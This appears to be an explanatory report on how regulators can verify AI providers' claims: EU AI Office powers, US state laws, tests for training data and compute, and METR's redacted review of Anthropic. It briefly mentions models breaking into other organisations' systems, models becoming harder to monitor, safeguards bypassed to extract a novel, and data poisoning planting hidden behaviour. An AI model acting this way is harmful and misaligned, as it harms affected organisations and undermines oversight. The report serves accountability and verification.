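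The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules, which took effect on 10 August. They allow the Commission to ask for access to everything a provider's own employees can reach, including source code, model weights and the computers that host the model. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, because the provider could otherwise see their questions and tune the model to them.

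In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Commission has five years after the infringement ends to impose the fine. Each request for information restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in the EU's Court of Justice.

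The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and a provider discuss open questions informally, according to Wilson Sonsini. It held these talks during the year before it could impose fines, with mixed results. In March 2026, an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but that larger ones were hesitant to share information, including the data summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

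### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes that the requests were less simple than the title suggests.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission chose companies that hadn't published the training-data form or hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to describe:

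- how they protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

Virkkunen wouldn't name the companies. She said not every provider had received the safety questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. If the Commission ever publishes a list of the recipients, a company missing from it might therefore have been unusually open.

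In October, Virkkunen disclosed in Dublin that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests after their models broke into other organisations' systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. The questions she described closely match the August questions, so she may have been talking about the same letters.

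In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A working system of incident reports should already have given the Commission much of the answer to the first question.

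Neither the Commission nor the companies seem to have published any replies, and the Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone yet. According to Euractiv, a provider that ignores a request gets a second one, and faces a fine if it ignores that too. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the Commission wouldn't say at the time which versions of the models were available in the EU, a basic fact for deciding whether the incident-reporting duty applied.

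### Thirty-six evaluators and a whistleblower tool

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is roughly one for each company that received a request. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Swiss think tank Pour Demain considers the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

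METR's recent study of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working for eleven weeks, to examine one question at one cooperating company. If all 36 evaluators did nothing else for 45 weeks a year, they could complete about 58 studies of that size, fewer than two for each of 30 providers. They also have to read notices and incident reports, and some providers will not cooperate. The office has at least strengthened its expertise by appointing a lead scientific adviser, Professor Alessandro Abate, who works on the safety and verification of AI systems, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

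With so few staff, the office depends on tips. PPC Land describes three ways to send them. The first is for complaints about AI systems that only the AI Office supervises. The second is only for companies that build products on another company's model and believe the model's provider has broken the rules. The third is presumably the whistleblower tool that Mätzler mentions. Two of the three require complainants to give their names, and the Commission keeps the files for ten years after closing a case.

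None of these routes seems designed for a newspaper that suspects a training-data summary is false. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) limits the complaints route to businesses that have built an AI system on the model. A newspaper could still write to the AI Office, but without the formal standing of a complainant.

Employees are the most promising source of evidence about many false statements. An engineer who knows that the company left a pirated book collection off its form can reveal in one message an omission that an outsider could spend years trying to prove. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

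### Weaker powers in California and New York

California and New York can punish a false statement, but their AI laws give officials much less power to discover one.

| | EU | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
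| Who can face it | Any provider of a general-purpose model | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Power to demand documents | Yes | None specific to AI | None specific to AI, but the new office can add reporting rules |
| Power to test the model | Yes | No | Not expressly |

The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. A Californian penalty of $1 million would be a minor expense for the same company, though bad publicity might cost it more.

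SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. To prove a violation, California's attorney general would have to rely on general powers of investigation or on an informant. Alabama's attorney general used such general powers to subpoena OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, although Alabama has no frontier AI law of this kind. SB 53 also requires large developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously through an internal channel, but those reports go to the company's own managers first.

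California's AB 2013 doesn't require developers to keep or hand over the records behind their training-data summaries, so an official who doubted a summary would have little to check it against.

### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Regulators can test a model even without access to its training data. The simplest test is to give the model the opening of a passage and check whether it continues the passage word for word. To have an even chance of repeating 50 tokens exactly, a model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average, since 0.986^50 ≈ 0.5. With an average of 30%, which would be good for unfamiliar prose, the chance is about 1 in 10^26. Exact repetition of a long passage is therefore strong evidence that the model was trained on it.

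In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues ran this test on books and open-weight models, whose probabilities anyone can calculate. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to repeat 50-token passages at least half the time. In January 2026 some of the same researchers tested commercial chatbots. They extracted nearly all of that novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only about 4% from GPT-4.1.

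That difference doesn't show that OpenAI used less of the book, because GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, and a failed test can't show that a text was absent from the training data. In the 2025 study, most of the models reproduced little of most of the books. Famous novels are also a special case because fans quote them all over the web, so a model could learn long passages without being trained on a copy of the book. For a regional news site, the test is likely to miss articles that were used, because a model trained on each article only once will rarely reproduce one.

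Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a passage, even if the model doesn't repeat it exactly. Models usually predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar text they haven't seen, so the tester measures how well the model predicts the passage and compares the result with models that weren't trained on it. Jamie Hayes and colleagues gave the method unusually good conditions in 2025 by training their own comparison models, with up to a billion parameters. In realistic settings, given one passage the model had seen and one it hadn't, the test would still pick the right one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many verdicts on single passages were so unstable that they were effectively random.

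A publisher with thousands of articles could combine many weak results into a stronger one, but it needs a fair comparison. If it compares articles from 2024 with articles from 2026 that the model can't have seen, the test may detect only that the news has changed. In 2024, researchers re-examined earlier successes and found this kind of flaw in several of them.

Website owners can prepare evidence in advance to help show whether a model was trained on their site. An owner generates 1,000 random sentences of the same kind, picks one at random and hides it on the site. A model that wasn't trained on the hidden sentence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting it better than all 999 others. In practice, a single copy has far too little effect on a model to detect. In 2024 experiments with a small model, a long sequence had to be repeated about 1,000 times before it could be detected, and providers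 routinely remove repeated text before training.

The AI Office could run all these tests under better conditions than a publisher can, because it can demand the model's weights, while most chatbots don't reveal their probabilities. It can also search the provider's stored data, which is simpler than testing the model. Making sure that the provider has handed over the data it actually used is harder.

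### Proving what went into a training run

Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to check a provider's account of a training run in 2023. During training, the provider saves copies of the model at regular intervals and records the data, code and random choices used between them. It gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that will no longer match if anyone alters the record. Afterwards the verifier repeats some stretches of the run and checks that each one leads from one saved copy to the next.

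Suppose the run has 1,000 stretches and the provider has lied about the data in 50 of them. Checking *m* stretches at random catches at least one lie with a probability of roughly:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^m

The chance of detection is 64% with 20 checks and 95% with 60. If the provider used a hidden dataset in only one stretch, 20 checks would find it 2% of the time.

Repeating 20 of 1,000 stretches of training takes 2% of the original compute. For the invented run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, that is 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than four times the total compute the Commission expects a general-purpose model to need. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the results won't match exactly even if the provider reported the run honestly, and the verifier has to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

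Choi and colleagues therefore added a check that needs less computation. A model briefly does better on the data it has just learned from, so the verifier can look for that improvement in the saved copies of the model without repeating the training. The check worked in their experiments, but those used models far smaller than today's. It would probably miss a few hundred altered documents, which can be enough to plant hidden behaviour.

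Neither check keeps the data secret from the verifier. A zero-knowledge proof would, because it lets a provider prove mathematically that it carried out a calculation without revealing the inputs. But these proofs take a lot of computation. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 pictures for an image model with 10 million parameters. A model with 240 billion parameters is 24,000 times as large, and each of its many thousands of training steps may use millions of tokens. For the next few years, giving a regulator confidential access looks much more realistic.

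These methods also verify only which data the provider used. Regulators can't use them to check whether the provider had a licence for that data or removed the author's name from it.

### Checking compute against chips and power

A false compute figure is easier to catch because large runs need many chips, which cost money, occupy buildings and use electricity. Suppose a provider reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, for a 35-day run. The table assumes chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second that draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling.

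| Chips the provider used | Power | Most the chips could have done | Utilisation implied by the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3.0 × 10^25 | 30% |
| 30,000 | 42 megawatts | 9.1 × 10^25 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3.0 × 10^26 | 3% |

The first row is believable, so the check wouldn't catch a provider that had really reached 40% and crossed the threshold. The last row is believable only if the chips spent most of their time on other work. That is the provider's best excuse, because the same chips can serve customers or run experiments. To test this explanation, the AI Office would need the provider's records of each job.

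The AI Office can also check a provider's compute figure against the model itself. Once it has the weights, it can count the parameters, and for a dense model it can then estimate training compute as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Only the token count would remain in dispute, so a provider that gave a false compute figure would also have to falsify its data records to match. The check is weaker for reinforcement learning, where total compute depends on how many attempts the model generated, including discarded ones.

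Records from the companies that rent out chips would be a useful independent source, but Article 91 lets the Commission request information only from the model's provider. A provider could split a training run between several rental companies and submit only some of the invoices.

Outsiders can do this check only roughly. They can estimate a data centre's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment, but the images don't show what its chips are doing. Kaplan's disclosure about Claude showed that even careful analysts' public estimates can be far wrong. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups complain that the Act's strictest duties rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify compute use and test results.

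### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which gave METR staff the most detailed recent look inside a frontier developer. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

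METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's ability index, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The speedup is fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain.

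None of the three legal duties would have revealed this acceleration. Training-data summaries have no field for a model's abilities. A training-run notice would, if anything, have misled regulators, because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Providers file incident reports only when something goes wrong. California's internal-use summaries come closest to covering it, but the developer decides what to assess.

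The access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a speed-up of 1.3.

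This mattered because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide whether its models have reached a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. In May, METR had said more bluntly that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) objected, among other things, that a staff survey used as evidence had too few participants and badly framed questions.

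### What Anthropic kept back

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could report the redactions because its agreement allowed it to disclose that they had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

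Readers therefore can't check the main conclusion. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. Outsiders would want to weigh such evidence themselves, though a trusted summary might be nearly as good if the evidence clearly supported one conclusion. Without the evidence, they can't settle, for example, the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli over how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

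METR didn't see everything either. It worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. That check would have tested a claim that outsiders have almost no other way to examine.

Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers go faster. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. This is a serious reason, because competitors have reason to copy a method that speeds up research, and their faster progress could make AI more dangerous as well as cost Anthropic money. But it covers the evidence readers most need to judge the pace of progress, and Anthropic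 alone decided which information it applied to.

Less was removed from earlier reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found no redactions important to its conclusions except those it noted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. However, they saw only the company's internal report. In the autumn, METR saw much more but could publish a smaller share of it.

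Better access won't be enough unless companies make claims that an assessor can test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers don't yet make structured, standardised statements about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. An assessor with all of a company's documents could check a compute figure, but would still have to make a judgement about a claim such as "catastrophic risk is low".

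A company can also end voluntary access whenever it wants. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full evidence. The AI Office could ask for much of that evidence under Article 91 if it needed it to check Anthropic's compliance, and Anthropic couldn't redact the parts it disliked. The Commission would have to keep any trade secrets confidential, so the public might learn no more than it did from METR.

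The Commission could also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, so the assessors who know these companies best may be the hardest to appoint.
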